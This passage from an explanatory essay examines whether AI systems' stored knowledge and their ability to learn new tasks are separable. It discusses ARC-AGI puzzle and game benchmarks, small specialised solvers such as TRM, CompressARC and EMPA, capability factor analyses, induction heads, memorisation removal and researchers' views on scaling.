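CompressARC still had help from its designers, who built the network to treat colours as interchangeable and to treat a rotated or reflected puzzle like the original. They also gave it operations suited to grids, such as shifting a pattern by one cell. Liao and Gu used the public training puzzles to improve this design, though the network itself never trained on them. They also trained a standard image network, a U-Net, on the example pairs from one puzzle at a time, and it solved only 0.75% of the puzzles. The U-Net also lacked CompressARC's compression method, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference came from the built-in assumptions.

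The design also limits what CompressARC can learn. It can extend a pattern over a short distance but not a long one. In a puzzle that required extending a pattern from the edge to the middle, it started correctly and then guessed.

### A thousand versions of each example

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025), in *Less is More*, introduced, has 7 million weights. It works with the puzzle $x$, its current answer $y$ and a scratchpad of numbers $z$. One small network $f$ does two jobs:

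$$z \leftarrow f(x, y, z), \qquad y \leftarrow f(y, z)$$

The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) updates its scratchpad six times, then revises its answer once. It runs this cycle three times in each round of improvement, for up to 16 rounds. TRM scored 44.6% on ARC-AGI-1 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-2.

TRM has no knowledge of language or history, but it was trained on many puzzles. Its training data included the benchmark's own puzzles and 160 from a related collection, with 1,000 altered versions of each example made by swapping colours and by rotating, reflecting or moving the grids. The data also included the example pairs from the evaluation puzzles, but not the answers to the test grids.

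During training, TRM learns a separate list of numbers to label each puzzle. In *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1*, Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues (2025) gave a released version of TRM the right grids with the wrong labels, and its accuracy fell from 40% to zero. They suggest that the label retrieves a program for that puzzle. If so, TRM learns the rule during training, from two or three examples and their altered versions, and recalls it when it answers. Its score is therefore evidence of learning only if we count the training as part of how TRM solves the puzzle. TRM would also probably need more training before it could attempt a puzzle with no label.

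The released model's accuracy also depended on voting. It scored 40% when it voted over 1,000 altered versions of each puzzle and 29.25% when it answered once. It scored 38.25% after the first of its repeated revisions and 40.5% after the last, so the recursion that gives the model its name added little accuracy when it answered.

Two other small networks trained from scratch did as well or better on ARC-AGI-1. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small transformer that learned from the puzzles in an hour and a half. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) reports the company's own result for a transformer with 75 million weights. Vakde notes that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also appears in the training puzzles, so these networks may be combining familiar concepts in new ways. That is a form of learning, but it is easier than also having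 to discover the concepts.

### Rules written by hand

*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* (Case and Danger, 2026) describes AlexNot, a program that writes other programs and has no neural network. It generates candidate rules as code, keeps the ones that describe the examples most compactly, and varies them to produce new candidates, much as evolution does. Hand-written pattern-matchers based on core knowledge guide the search. People can read the resulting rules. AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 evaluation puzzles, using only 30 seconds of CPU time per puzzle.

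AlexNot can find a rule that nobody wrote for it, but its designers chose in advance which patterns it would look for. Case and Danger, who don't recommend a return to purely symbolic AI, combined AlexNot with NVARC, the neural system that won the 2025 competition with 24.03%. The combined system scored 31.53% on the competition leaderboard. The two scores may not cover exactly the same puzzles, but the result suggests that AlexNot and NVARC solve partly different sets of puzzles.

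The table compares these systems with two large language models from 2025. The systems weren't all tested on the same puzzles, so small differences mean little.

| System | Weights | Main source of knowledge | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC | 76,000 | Design of the network | 20 | About 4 |
| TRM | 7 million | Design and similar puzzles | 44.6 | 7.8 |
| Vakde's transformer | Not stated | Similar puzzles | 44 | 7 |
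| Cognizant's transformer | 75 million | Design and similar puzzles | About 76 | About 17 |
| AlexNot | None | Hand-written patterns | Not reported | 13.33 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 671 billion | Internet-scale text | 15.8 | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Undisclosed | Internet-scale text | 37.0 | 4.9 |

TRM's score on the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles was almost three times DeepSeek-R1's, although DeepSeek-R1 has about 96,000 times as many weights. DeepSeek-R1 is far better at answering factual questions, because TRM can't process text. The two systems therefore show a double dissociation between stored knowledge and performance on these puzzles. But TRM had trained extensively on this one kind of puzzle, so its advantage comes partly from specialised practice.

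The small systems did much worse on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles usually combine several rules. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (Vahdati, Aioanei and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 82 approaches and found that scores typically fell by a factor of two to three from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2. The scores of the four small networks in the table fell further, by a factor of about 4.5 to 6.3. So far, learning without broad knowledge has worked mainly on the simpler puzzles.

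### Ninety video games

EMPA, the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent, has to gather its own evidence, unlike the systems above, which all learn from examples that someone else chose. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested EMPA and 300 people on 90 games that were simpler than Atari games but posed similar problems. In one game, the player pushes boxes into holes to clear a path to a key, which opens the exit.

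EMPA describes a game as a short program that specifies how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and how the player wins or loses. It uses Bayesian updating to find the program that best explains its observations. For a game with ten types of object, there are more than $3.6 \times 10^{37}$ possible programs. If they were all equally likely, identifying the right one would take about 125 bits of information.

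To explore, EMPA looks for types of object that it has never seen touch each other and plans how to bring them together, even if that takes many moves and earns no points. To win, it simulates moves in its current program, breaks the goal into smaller steps (such as getting the key first), and favours moves that bring it closer to the next step.

Tsividis and colleagues defined learning efficiency as

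$$\kappa = \frac{c}{n} \cdot \frac{c}{s}$$

Here $n$ is the number of levels in the game, $c$ is the number the player finishes, and $s$ is the number of steps that takes. A player who finishes all five levels of a game in 1,000 steps scores 0.005, while one who finishes only two in the same number of steps scores 0.0008.

EMPA was more efficient than people in about two-thirds of the 90 games, and within a factor of ten of their efficiency in 79. People were more than 100 times as efficient as a standard deep reinforcement-learning system in 67 games. In the game with the boxes, EMPA finished all five levels in fewer than 1,000 steps, while the deep-learning system took 250,000 steps to finish two and never finished the rest.

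EMPA has a lot of built-in knowledge about games, though none about the wider world. It receives a list of objects and their positions, so it doesn't have to find objects in an image. Its programs use part of a language designed for writing games of this type, which includes concepts such as pushing, destroying and picking up. An *ARC-AGI-3* game based on mirrored movement might have rules that this language can't express, in which case EMPA couldn't find the right program however much evidence it had.

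GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, chose its own notation for the games it played. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) sees this as vindicating his long campaign for symbolic world models, though he says the key unknown is how robust the ability is.

EMPA also allows a cleaner test than a comparison between unrelated systems. Tsividis and colleagues replaced its planned exploration with mostly random exploration but left its built-in knowledge of games unchanged. The altered agent failed badly in games where the player must take several steps in the right order before discovering how to win. This is direct evidence that relevant knowledge isn't enough without good exploration.

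### Thousands of actions per level

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025) reports on a competition that tested early systems on three private games. Systems without a language model took first and second place.

The winner, StochasticGoose, uses a small image network to predict which actions will change the screen, then tries those actions more often. In one public game, it made nearly 350 clicks with no result before it learned what it could click on. Blind Squirrel, the runner-up, builds a map of the screens it has seen and avoids actions that change nothing or lead back to an earlier screen. After making progress, it trains a small network to estimate which actions lead towards the next success.

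| System | Uses a language model | Score (%) | Levels finished | Total actions per level finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StochasticGoose | No | 12.58 | 18 | 14,220 |
| Fluxonian | Yes | 8.04 | 5 | 2,378 |
| Blind Squirrel | No | 6.71 | 13 | 8,393 |
| Play Zero Agent | Yes | 4.37 | 5 | 1,445 |

The last column includes actions on levels the system never finished. The two systems without language models finished more levels, but they used far more actions per level. ARC Prize also found that some preview games were too easy to win by trying many actions at random, and it set out to make later games harder to win this way.

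StochasticGoose learned during play which actions had effects. But it took thousands of actions per level, which is persistent search rather than sample-efficient learning, so its win is much weaker evidence for learning without knowledge than EMPA's results are.

### Language models that know a lot and learn little

Most claims that language models have one ability without the other describe a model with wide knowledge that does badly at something new. When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Chollet argued that frontier systems passed existing tests easily because those tests measured knowledge more than reasoning, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*.

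Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, finds it striking that GPT-5.6 Sol could work on open mathematical problems and train a smaller model on its own, yet scored 7.8% on *ARC-AGI-3*. He interprets the score to mean that the model solved fewer than one in ten games, and says that people reliably score above 90%. Both claims exaggerate the contrast. The score measures efficiency as well as success, and OpenAI put the average human tester at 48% on the public games. The harness also deleted the model's reasoning after every action.

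Later systems have scored much higher. In 2025, the best ARC-AGI-2 score among the ordinary language models that Jolicoeur-Martineau listed was 16%, for Grok 4. GPT-5.6 Sol later scored 92.5%, and Astra did the same for *ARC-AGI-3* within months. The early results still show that a model can have enormous knowledge and fail at a particular kind of new task, but not that language models in general can't learn such tasks.

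The other half of a double dissociation would be a language model that stores little knowledge but learns well. The small open-source model that won the first *ARC-AGI-3* milestone prize is a possible example, since small models usually store fewer facts. But it played by writing Python, so it still relied on a good deal of stored knowledge.

There may be no clear example of one ability without the other because language models need knowledge to learn. ARC Prize (2025) argues that the models' reasoning is tied to what they know, whereas human reasoning is not. Vahdati and colleagues agree about current systems, noting that the winners of the 2025 competition needed hundreds of thousands of artificial examples to reach 24% on ARC-AGI-2. But ARC Prize overstates the contrast with people. In Dubey and colleagues' browser game, people took about eleven times as long when they lost the visual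 cues they relied on.

### Do models that know more also learn better?

Single cases may not be typical, so researchers also look for patterns across many models and tests. If the models that do well on one test usually do well on the others, one underlying ability may explain most of the differences in their scores.

Factor analysis is a way to check this. In the simplest version, model $i$'s standardised score on test $j$ is

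$$x_{ij} = \lambda_j g_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $g_i$ is the model's level of a general ability that nobody measures directly. The loading $\lambda_j$ measures how strongly the test depends on that ability, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is everything specific to the test. The equation predicts that the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. For example, tests with loadings of 0.9 and 0.8 should have a correlation of 0.72. If a group of reasoning tests correlate with each other much more strongly than their loadings predict, the analysis needs a second factor.

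Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed 29 language models on 27 tasks. To explain the results, they needed three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. They concluded that the models' capabilities are not a single ability.

In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) analyzed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. The scores were positively correlated, and a strong general factor accounted for much of the pattern. They also found a narrower factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the general factor reflects something like intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models have already learned.

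Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reached a similar result in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025). It used principal component analysis, a related method that finds the combinations of scores on which models differ most. The largest component was general capability. The second set apart models that were good at acting over many steps but weaker at mathematics and vision, a profile typical of Anthropic's Claude models.

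In these studies, models that are better at one thing tend to be better at others. This makes it unlikely that knowledge and reasoning are completely independent across language models. But the correlation may exist because developers improve many things at once. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because older children have bigger feet and know more words. Similarly, newer language models usually have more data, more computation and better training than older ones. To remove this effect, researchers would have to compare models of similar size and date.

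Sharma and colleagues' test of six models comes closer to such a comparison, because the models were almost equal at repairing Python projects but performed very differently in the esoteric languages. However, six models are far too few for a factor analysis.

Many publicly available models are modified versions of the same few base models, so 591 models don't provide 591 independent pieces of evidence. A factor can also reflect only what the tests measure. All three analyses came out before the full *ARC-AGI-3* and used fixed sets of questions, which don't require a model to explore. A "reasoning" factor based on such questions may largely measure how well models apply procedures they learned in training.

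### Setting knowledge beside game scores

A more direct check would compare each model's score on a test of factual knowledge with its score in unfamiliar games. AA-Omniscience, from the company Artificial Analysis, could serve as the knowledge test. It rewards correct answers and penalises wrong ones, on a scale from −100 to +100. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon came first with 54, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026). ARC Prize's results page lists the same model at 99.09% on *ARC-AGI-3*.

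The model with the best knowledge score also does extremely well in the games. But one model can't establish a correlation, and adding the other leading models might not help much. GPT-6.2, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon all score between 97% and 100% on *ARC-AGI-3*, a range so narrow that even a strong relationship between the two abilities would be hard to detect. A useful sample would need models released before scores got this high, all tested with similar harnesses.

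AA-Omniscience also measures how well a model recognises what it doesn't know. A model that answers 60% of the questions correctly and gets the rest wrong scores 20, while one that answers 60% correctly and declines the rest scores 60. This skill could help in a game, where a player who is too confident in an early theory stops testing it. A simple accuracy score would therefore be a better measure of stored knowledge for this comparison.

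### Where a network keeps facts

Researchers can also look for separate machinery inside a single model. A transformer alternates attention, which brings in information from other tokens, with feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. Geva and colleagues (2021), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, wrote the output of a feed-forward layer as

$$\mathrm{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

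The list $x$ represents the text up to a given position. Each key $k_i$ responds to a certain kind of text, and the function $f$ reduces or removes weak matches. A strong match adds the value $v_i$, which makes certain next words more likely. People who examined the texts that activated individual keys could usually say what those texts had in common. The texts often shared a particular word or phrase in the lower layers, and more often a topic or meaning in the upper layers.

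This formula looks much like the one for attention, which also adds up values according to how well their keys match. But the keys and values in a feed-forward layer are weights fixed by training, while attention computes them from the input text. Feed-forward layers are therefore suited to storing facts, and attention is suited to using new information.

The division between attention and feed-forward layers isn't complete. To answer "What is the capital of France?", the network needs information about "France" at the position where it produces the answer, and only attention can move it there. Learning from a prompt also uses feed-forward layers, which help the network interpret the words.

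### How a network continues a new pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) studies the circuit that continues repeated patterns. Suppose a story introduces a character called Zorvik Tallow, a name that never appeared in training. One attention head records, at the position of "Tallow", that the previous word was "Zorvik". When "Zorvik" appears again, a second head, called the induction head, uses that record to locate "Tallow" and make it the likely next word.

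"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In models with at least two layers, in-context learning improved abruptly early in training, at the same time as induction heads formed. Removing the induction heads from small attention-only models greatly reduced in-context learning. For larger models, the evidence that induction heads cause most in-context learning is mainly correlational.

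The researchers also found that some induction heads match items that are similar rather than identical, which could help with more abstract patterns. Even so, a player who meets a green block for the first time can't find out what it does by looking up what followed an earlier one.

### Removing memorised text

Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, tried to remove memorisation from trained models and see what was left. Their method depends on curvature, which is how sharply a model's error rises when its weights change in a given direction. Directions that help with many different texts have high curvature on average. Directions that help the model recite a single passage have low average curvature, because changing them greatly affects the error on that passage but hardly affects it on others. They removed the low-curvature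 directions.

The edited language model lost most of its ability to recite memorised passages. It remained about as good at logical reasoning tasks and at answering questions from a supplied passage, but became worse at arithmetic and at answering factual questions from memory.

Removing the directions impaired factual recall more than the use of facts from the prompt. This dissociation occurred within a single network, so differences in design or training data can't explain it. The removal also impaired arithmetic, although Ruis and colleagues had argued that using a learned procedure is unlike retrieval. The arithmetic result fits a broad definition of knowledge retrieval that includes some procedures.

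For a double dissociation, researchers would also have to damage a model's use of context while leaving its factual recall intact. Olsson and colleagues' removal of induction heads is a step toward this, but they used different and much smaller models. Logic problems and reading questions are also familiar kinds of task, so the edited model may have solved them with methods the edit left intact. These results don't show whether it could have worked out the rules of an unfamiliar game. Researchers could test this directly by making the same edit to a model that can finish *ARC-AGI-3* games, then comparing how much its play and its factual recall decline.

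### Separate parts can serve one ability

A model may need both its learning and its retrieval mechanisms to learn anything complicated, so learning and knowing wouldn't be separate abilities even if those mechanisms were cleanly separated inside the network. GPT-5.4 solved nearly all its Brainfuck problems by writing programs in Python, which it already knew. It had to use the documentation and test results in its context as well as the knowledge of Python in its weights. Without that knowledge, it would probably learn to use Brainfuck much less well, even if every induction head still worked.

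A system can also have one ability without the other even when the two share machinery. Piano playing and typing both use the fingers, but practising one doesn't guarantee skill at the other. In EMPA, exploration and planning use the same program describing the game, yet replacing only the exploration method made the agent fail. A map of a model's parts doesn't show which abilities depend on them, so researchers have to change a part and measure what the model can still do.

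## Does scaling close the gap?

Scaling a language model once meant pre-training a larger network on more text. Developers now also scale reinforcement learning, test-time compute, the variety of tasks a model practises on, and the memory it can use while it works. Any of these could affect how well a model learns something unfamiliar, but developers usually increase several at once, so it is seldom clear which one raised a new model's score.

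### From 0% to 98.5%

The longest record comes from the foundation's two older tests, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025), in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of grids. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, people take about 30 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and about 300 seconds to solve an average ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. Vahdati and colleagues cite a study in which the average online worker solved 77% of ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles, and another in which the average participant scored 60% on ARC-AGI-2.

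The figures for models up to 2024 come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). Those for GPT-4.5 and o3 on ARC-AGI-2 come from The Decoder, those for late 2025 from ARC Prize (2025), and those for February 2026 from Vahdati and colleagues. The rest come from ARC Prize's results page.

| Date | System | ARC-AGI-1 (%) | Cost per puzzle ($) | ARC-AGI-2 (%) | Cost per puzzle ($) |
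|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | GPT-3 | 0 | – | – | – |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | 5 | – | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 6 attempts | 75.7 | 26 | – | – |
| December 2024 | o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 87.5 | 4,560 | – | – |
| 2025 | GPT-4.5 | – | – | 0 | – |
| 2025 | o3 | – | – | 1–2 | – |
| Late 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | – | 37.6 | 2.20 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.0 | 1.88 | 68.8 | – |
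| February 2026 | Gemini 3 Deep Think | Over 96 | 7.17 | 84.6 | 13.62 |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.5 | – | 92.5 | – |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 98.5 | – | 95.0 | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5 | – | 95.8 | – |

Scaling up pre-training alone did very little to close the gap. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4o, models became far better at examinations, programming and translation, but their ARC-AGI-1 score rose by only five percentage points. A program that searched through combinations of hand-written operations had already reached about 20% in a 2020 competition. The ARC Prize Foundation says that base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026, six years after GPT-3.

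Chollet explained this by describing a language model as a store of small programs. The prompt selects a program, and the model runs it on the new input. More pre-training adds programs, but a puzzle with a new rule needs one that isn't in the store, and on this view a base model can't put it together from the parts it has.

A later comparison also counts against size as the explanation. GPT-3 had 175 billion weights and scored 0%. In August 2026, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion weights according to its name, scored 87.5%. This shows that a huge network wasn't necessary, but not what made the difference, because the smaller model was almost certainly trained on more text and with much more reinforcement learning.

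OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model, was the first to break the pattern. ARC Prize tested it on 100 private puzzles, once with six attempts at each puzzle and once with 1,024. The first run used 33.5 million tokens and the second 5.7 billion. Both come to about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra test-time compute went into more attempts, not longer ones. With 171 times as many attempts, the share of puzzles o3 failed fell from 24.3% to 12.5%. The extra compute clearly helped, but it was extremely expensive. The larger run cost $4,560 per puzzle by ARC Prize's estimate, which is based on the price of the later o3-pro, while a person would solve one for about $5.

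The jump from GPT-4o to o3 can't be credited to test-time compute alone. OpenAI also gave o3 more reinforcement learning and trained it on 75% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training puzzles. When ARC Prize published the result, it had not tested a version that hadn't trained on the puzzles, so nobody outside OpenAI could say how much that training contributed. Chollet suggested that o3 searches through possible chains of thought while another model judges them, but he acknowledged that this was speculation.

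Costs then fell quickly. Vahdati and colleagues report a 390-fold drop in about a year, from roughly $4,500 per puzzle for o3 to $12 for GPT-5.2 Pro, but say that most of it came from making fewer attempts in parallel. The drop is smaller when measured from o3's six-attempt run at $26. Opus 4.6 was about 14 times cheaper than that run and scored 17 points higher.

Scores dropped temporarily with ARC-AGI-2. ARC Prize had warned that o3 might score below 30% on it, and o3 scored 1% or 2% (OpenAI had by then released a different version of the model from the one ARC Prize first tested). Vahdati and colleagues found that every type of system lost about half to two-thirds of its score from ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2, and they interpreted this as a fundamental limit on combining rules. That interpretation no longer holds, because GPT-6.2 loses less than three points between the tests. Ten of the models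 on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, so that test is no longer useful for comparing the best systems.

### Training on the puzzle itself

Test-time training changes a model's weights for each puzzle, whereas a reasoning model such as o3 keeps its weights fixed and generates longer reasoning.

Suppose a puzzle has three example pairs. The software hides the output of one pair and asks the model to predict it from the other two. Doing this for each pair gives three practice problems whose answers the software already knows. It can rotate and reflect all the grids in a problem together, which gives eight versions of each, or 24 problems, and swapping colours gives many more. A rule such as "objects fall down" may become "objects fall left", but the altered examples still demonstrate it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce the error

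$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i, \{(x_j, y_j)\}_{j \neq i}\big)$$

Here $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and output grids of pair $i$, and all the other pairs $j$ serve as examples. The error is small when the model gives the hidden output a high probability. After brief training, the model solves the real test grid, often in several rotated versions. In that case, the software rotates the answers back and takes a vote. Before the next puzzle, the software discards the adjusted weights and restores the originals.

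Test-time training works well with small models. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning* reported up to six times the accuracy of models that were trained on such puzzles beforehand but whose weights stayed fixed during the test. In the foundation's 2024 competition, test-time training reached 53.5% on the private ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. NVARC, the 2025 winner, used it with a model of 4 billion weights and scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% but cost eleven times as much per puzzle.

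These results complicate the claim that base models can't handle new rules. If a model can solve a puzzle after brief training on three examples, but not after reading the same examples in a prompt, its weights must already have been close to a solution. Test-time training may therefore supply the step Chollet thought was missing, by assembling a new program in the weights. But the winning teams also trained their models on large numbers of artificial puzzles before the test, so part of each score came from that practice.

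### Practice on nearby puzzles

ARC Prize suspects that training on similar puzzles also helped commercial models. Every ARC puzzle has its own rule and the test puzzles are private, so a model can't just memorise the answers. But a developer can train a model on so many similar puzzles that almost any private one resembles something it has seen.

*ARC-AGI-3* describes how a model can invent puzzles in the style of the public ones and then train on its own successful attempts, in a loop that could produce millions of puzzles without human writers. A model trained on that many would hardly need to adapt during the test.

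Chollet said in March 2026 that he believed OpenAI had spent tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute in 2025 on training models for ARC-AGI-2, according to a Fast Company article quoted by Yuli Ban in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*. He called this "preemptive brute forcing", because the developer tries to guess every possible puzzle in advance, and he expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3 at greater expense. OpenAI has not published the training details that would confirm or refute his belief.

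The direct evidence is limited. Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code unprompted, which shows that it had seen ARC material. But the puzzles have been online since 2019, and a model could learn the code without practising any of them. ARC Prize says it isn't sure how much training on such data raised scores.

Cognizant's small transformer, which trained only on ARC data, scored 76% on ARC-AGI-1, almost matching the average online worker. On ARC-AGI-2 it scored 17%, far below the average participant's 60%. Specialised practice alone can therefore explain a good score on the first test. A score of 95% on the second needs something more, perhaps general reasoning ability or a much larger supply of harder practice puzzles.

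Comparing two recent models also makes high ARC-AGI-2 scores look less informative. Inkling 2 Small and Claude Sonnet 5.5 both scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, and they scored 81.7% and 83.9%, respectively, on ARC-AGI-2. On the interactive games, they scored 2.55% and 72.44%, according to ARC Prize's results page. Differences between harnesses may account for part of that gap. Even so, whatever produced Inkling 2 Small's high puzzle score did not enable it to learn the games under its test conditions.

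### Learning how to learn from many worlds

Practice on a wide variety of tasks can teach a model how to learn, rather than just giving it a collection of stored answers. Suppose an agent is trained in thousands of worlds, and a red lever opens the door in half of them and floods the room in the other half. No fixed rule about red levers will do well, so storing one in the weights is of little use. A better policy is to try the lever when it is safe, remember what happened, and act on it. Training that rewards success across all the worlds will favour this policy.

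DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team used this idea in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). Their agent, AdA, lived in simulated three-dimensional rooms where objects could change into other objects when they touched. The software generated an enormous number of tasks with different layouts, goals and rules, and often hid some of the rules from the agent. AdA had several attempts at each task and kept its memory from one attempt to the next. With $K$ attempts, training aimed to maximise

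$$J = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{K} R_k\right]$$

where $R_k$ is the reward from attempt $k$ and the average is over tasks. Adding up the attempts makes exploration worthwhile. Suppose that testing an unknown object costs one point now and earns three extra points on every later attempt. An agent with one attempt should leave the object alone, while an agent with five gains $4 \times 3 - 1 = 11$ points by testing it.

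At test time, AdA's weights were fixed and the tasks were new, but it still improved from one attempt to the next, about as quickly as people did on hand-designed tasks. Larger networks, longer memories and a bigger pool of training tasks all helped, as did an automatic curriculum that selected tasks that were neither too easy nor impossible for the agent. This is a form of scaling, but mostly of the variety of experience. The same amount of training on a few tasks could have led the agent to memorise them, as Raventós and colleagues' transformers did when trained on few regression problems.

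Later projects have used broader sets of tasks and stronger starting models. *Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) trained an agent on tens of millions of randomly generated two-dimensional physics problems. Without further training, the agent could solve some human-designed problems it had not seen before. When trained further on a difficult problem, it learned faster than an agent trained from scratch. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, announced in 2025, builds on a Gemini language model. It follows instructions in video games it was not trained on, and its developers use its play in new worlds to train later versions. SIMA 2 usually receives its goal in words, so it faces less uncertainty than a player who must also discover what counts as winning.

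AdA shows that reinforcement learning across many environments can store a method of learning in the weights, but this isn't evidence that language-model developers have achieved the same with their own training. These developers rarely publish which environments they use.

### What counts as new?

If a model has trained on a very large number of tasks, a test task may not be new in any important sense. Suppose every puzzle applies three operations in order, drawn from a set of 200 that includes reflecting a shape and filling a hole. There are $200^3$, or 8 million, possible puzzles. A model trained on one million of them has not seen the other seven million, but it has probably learned every operation they use.

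An unfamiliar puzzle of this kind lies between known cases. Solving it takes more than recall, because the solver must work out which of 8 million combinations fits the examples, and this requires about 23 bits of information that the weights don't contain. But if the designer invents a 201st operation that can't be built from the others, the million practice puzzles may not help much.

ARC-AGI-1 seems to be mostly of the easier kind, because its training puzzles contain the concepts that its evaluation puzzles need. Vakde considers this overlap useful for testing how well a system learns from a small, fixed amount of data. Chollet's account of o3 also implies that working between known cases can be real adaptation. He wrote that coping with novelty requires a store of reusable functions and the ability to recombine them into a new program for the task. By that standard, a model that combines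 three operations during the test has adapted to the puzzle, whereas it only has to recognise the combination if the developer generated it in advance and trained the model on it.

An evaluator can't tell from one correct answer whether a model learned the task or retrieved what it already knew. They would need to know the training data, or vary how far the test tasks are from it and measure how fast performance falls. The foundation now recommends making private tests unlike any public examples. This can't guarantee that the tasks are completely new, but people also rely on prior knowledge in unfamiliar situations. The players in Dubey and colleagues' browser game learned it quickly because they already knew about ladders and keys.

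### Who thinks scaling will be enough?

ARC Prize doubts that the methods behind today's reasoning models will make them as flexible as people. It argues that these methods can automate a field if the base model knows enough about it and answers can be checked exactly. Programming and mathematics meet both conditions. In fields that don't meet them, developers first have to collect the knowledge and build the checker, which is slow and expensive. The foundation therefore sees the models as still tied to specific training, although that training now covers ways of reasoning about a task as well as the task's data. In 2025, it listed separating knowledge from reasoning among the new ideas AI still needed.

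According to The Decoder, Chollet thinks that making models bigger no longer advances intelligence by itself, and that the decisive change came in 2024, when systems began adapting to problems at test time. He expects future systems to combine neural networks, which recognise patterns quickly, with symbolic reasoning. He therefore objects mainly to scaling pre-training without a mechanism for adapting, not to all scaling.

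Three other researchers expressed doubts in 2025 interviews with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI, argued that the years of reliable progress from scaling were ending and that new research ideas were needed. He was most concerned that models generalise much worse than people. He compared a model to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, and a person to one who practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. Most of us would expect the second student to do better in a later career.

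Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that a language model learns to imitate what people write and has no goal in the world against which to check its predictions. An animal expects something to happen, sees what happens, and learns from the difference throughout its life. Sutton thinks that a system able to do this would not need a separate training stage, and that language models are a poor foundation for such a system. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable outcomes answers part of his objection, since the model then acts and receives a reward. But once developers release the model, its weights no longer update in response to what happens.

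Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel that pre-training both fills the network with knowledge and builds the circuits that let it reason and learn in context. He suspected that models rely too much on the knowledge, and would like to strip most of it away to leave a small "cognitive core" that looks up facts when it needs them. This is close to what ARC Prize means by separating knowledge from reasoning. The separation may be difficult in practice, since Merullo and colleagues found that the edit that removed memorised text from a model also damaged its arithmetic.

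Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has long argued that text is the wrong starting point. He thinks a system needs to learn from video and other sensory data how the physical world behaves, and to plan with the resulting world model. He wants it to predict an abstract description of what comes next, because most of the fine detail in video, such as the movement of every leaf, is unpredictable and unimportant.

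Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, defended scaling in his 2026 interview with Patel. He said that reinforcement learning was now showing steady gains with more compute, as pre-training had before it, and that he expected it to generalise in the same way. Early language models trained on narrow collections of text didn't generalise well, but models trained on most of the internet did. Reinforcement learning began with narrow subjects such as competition mathematics and has been moving to a much wider range of tasks. If he is right, a model trained on some tasks may also be able to do others. The analogy is plausible, but the internet already contained an enormous variety of text, whereas someone has to build reinforcement-learning environments or have a model build them.

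OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is the strongest recent result in favour of scaling. OpenAI credits it to years of research and large investments in pre-training, reinforcement learning and alignment, but doesn't say how much each contributed. The announcement therefore supports the claim that the current approach can produce a system that learns small games efficiently, but not that more computation alone was responsible. OpenAI's president Greg Brockman went much further at the launch, saying that people may look back and decide that AGI was created at about this time, perhaps with this model, according to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*.

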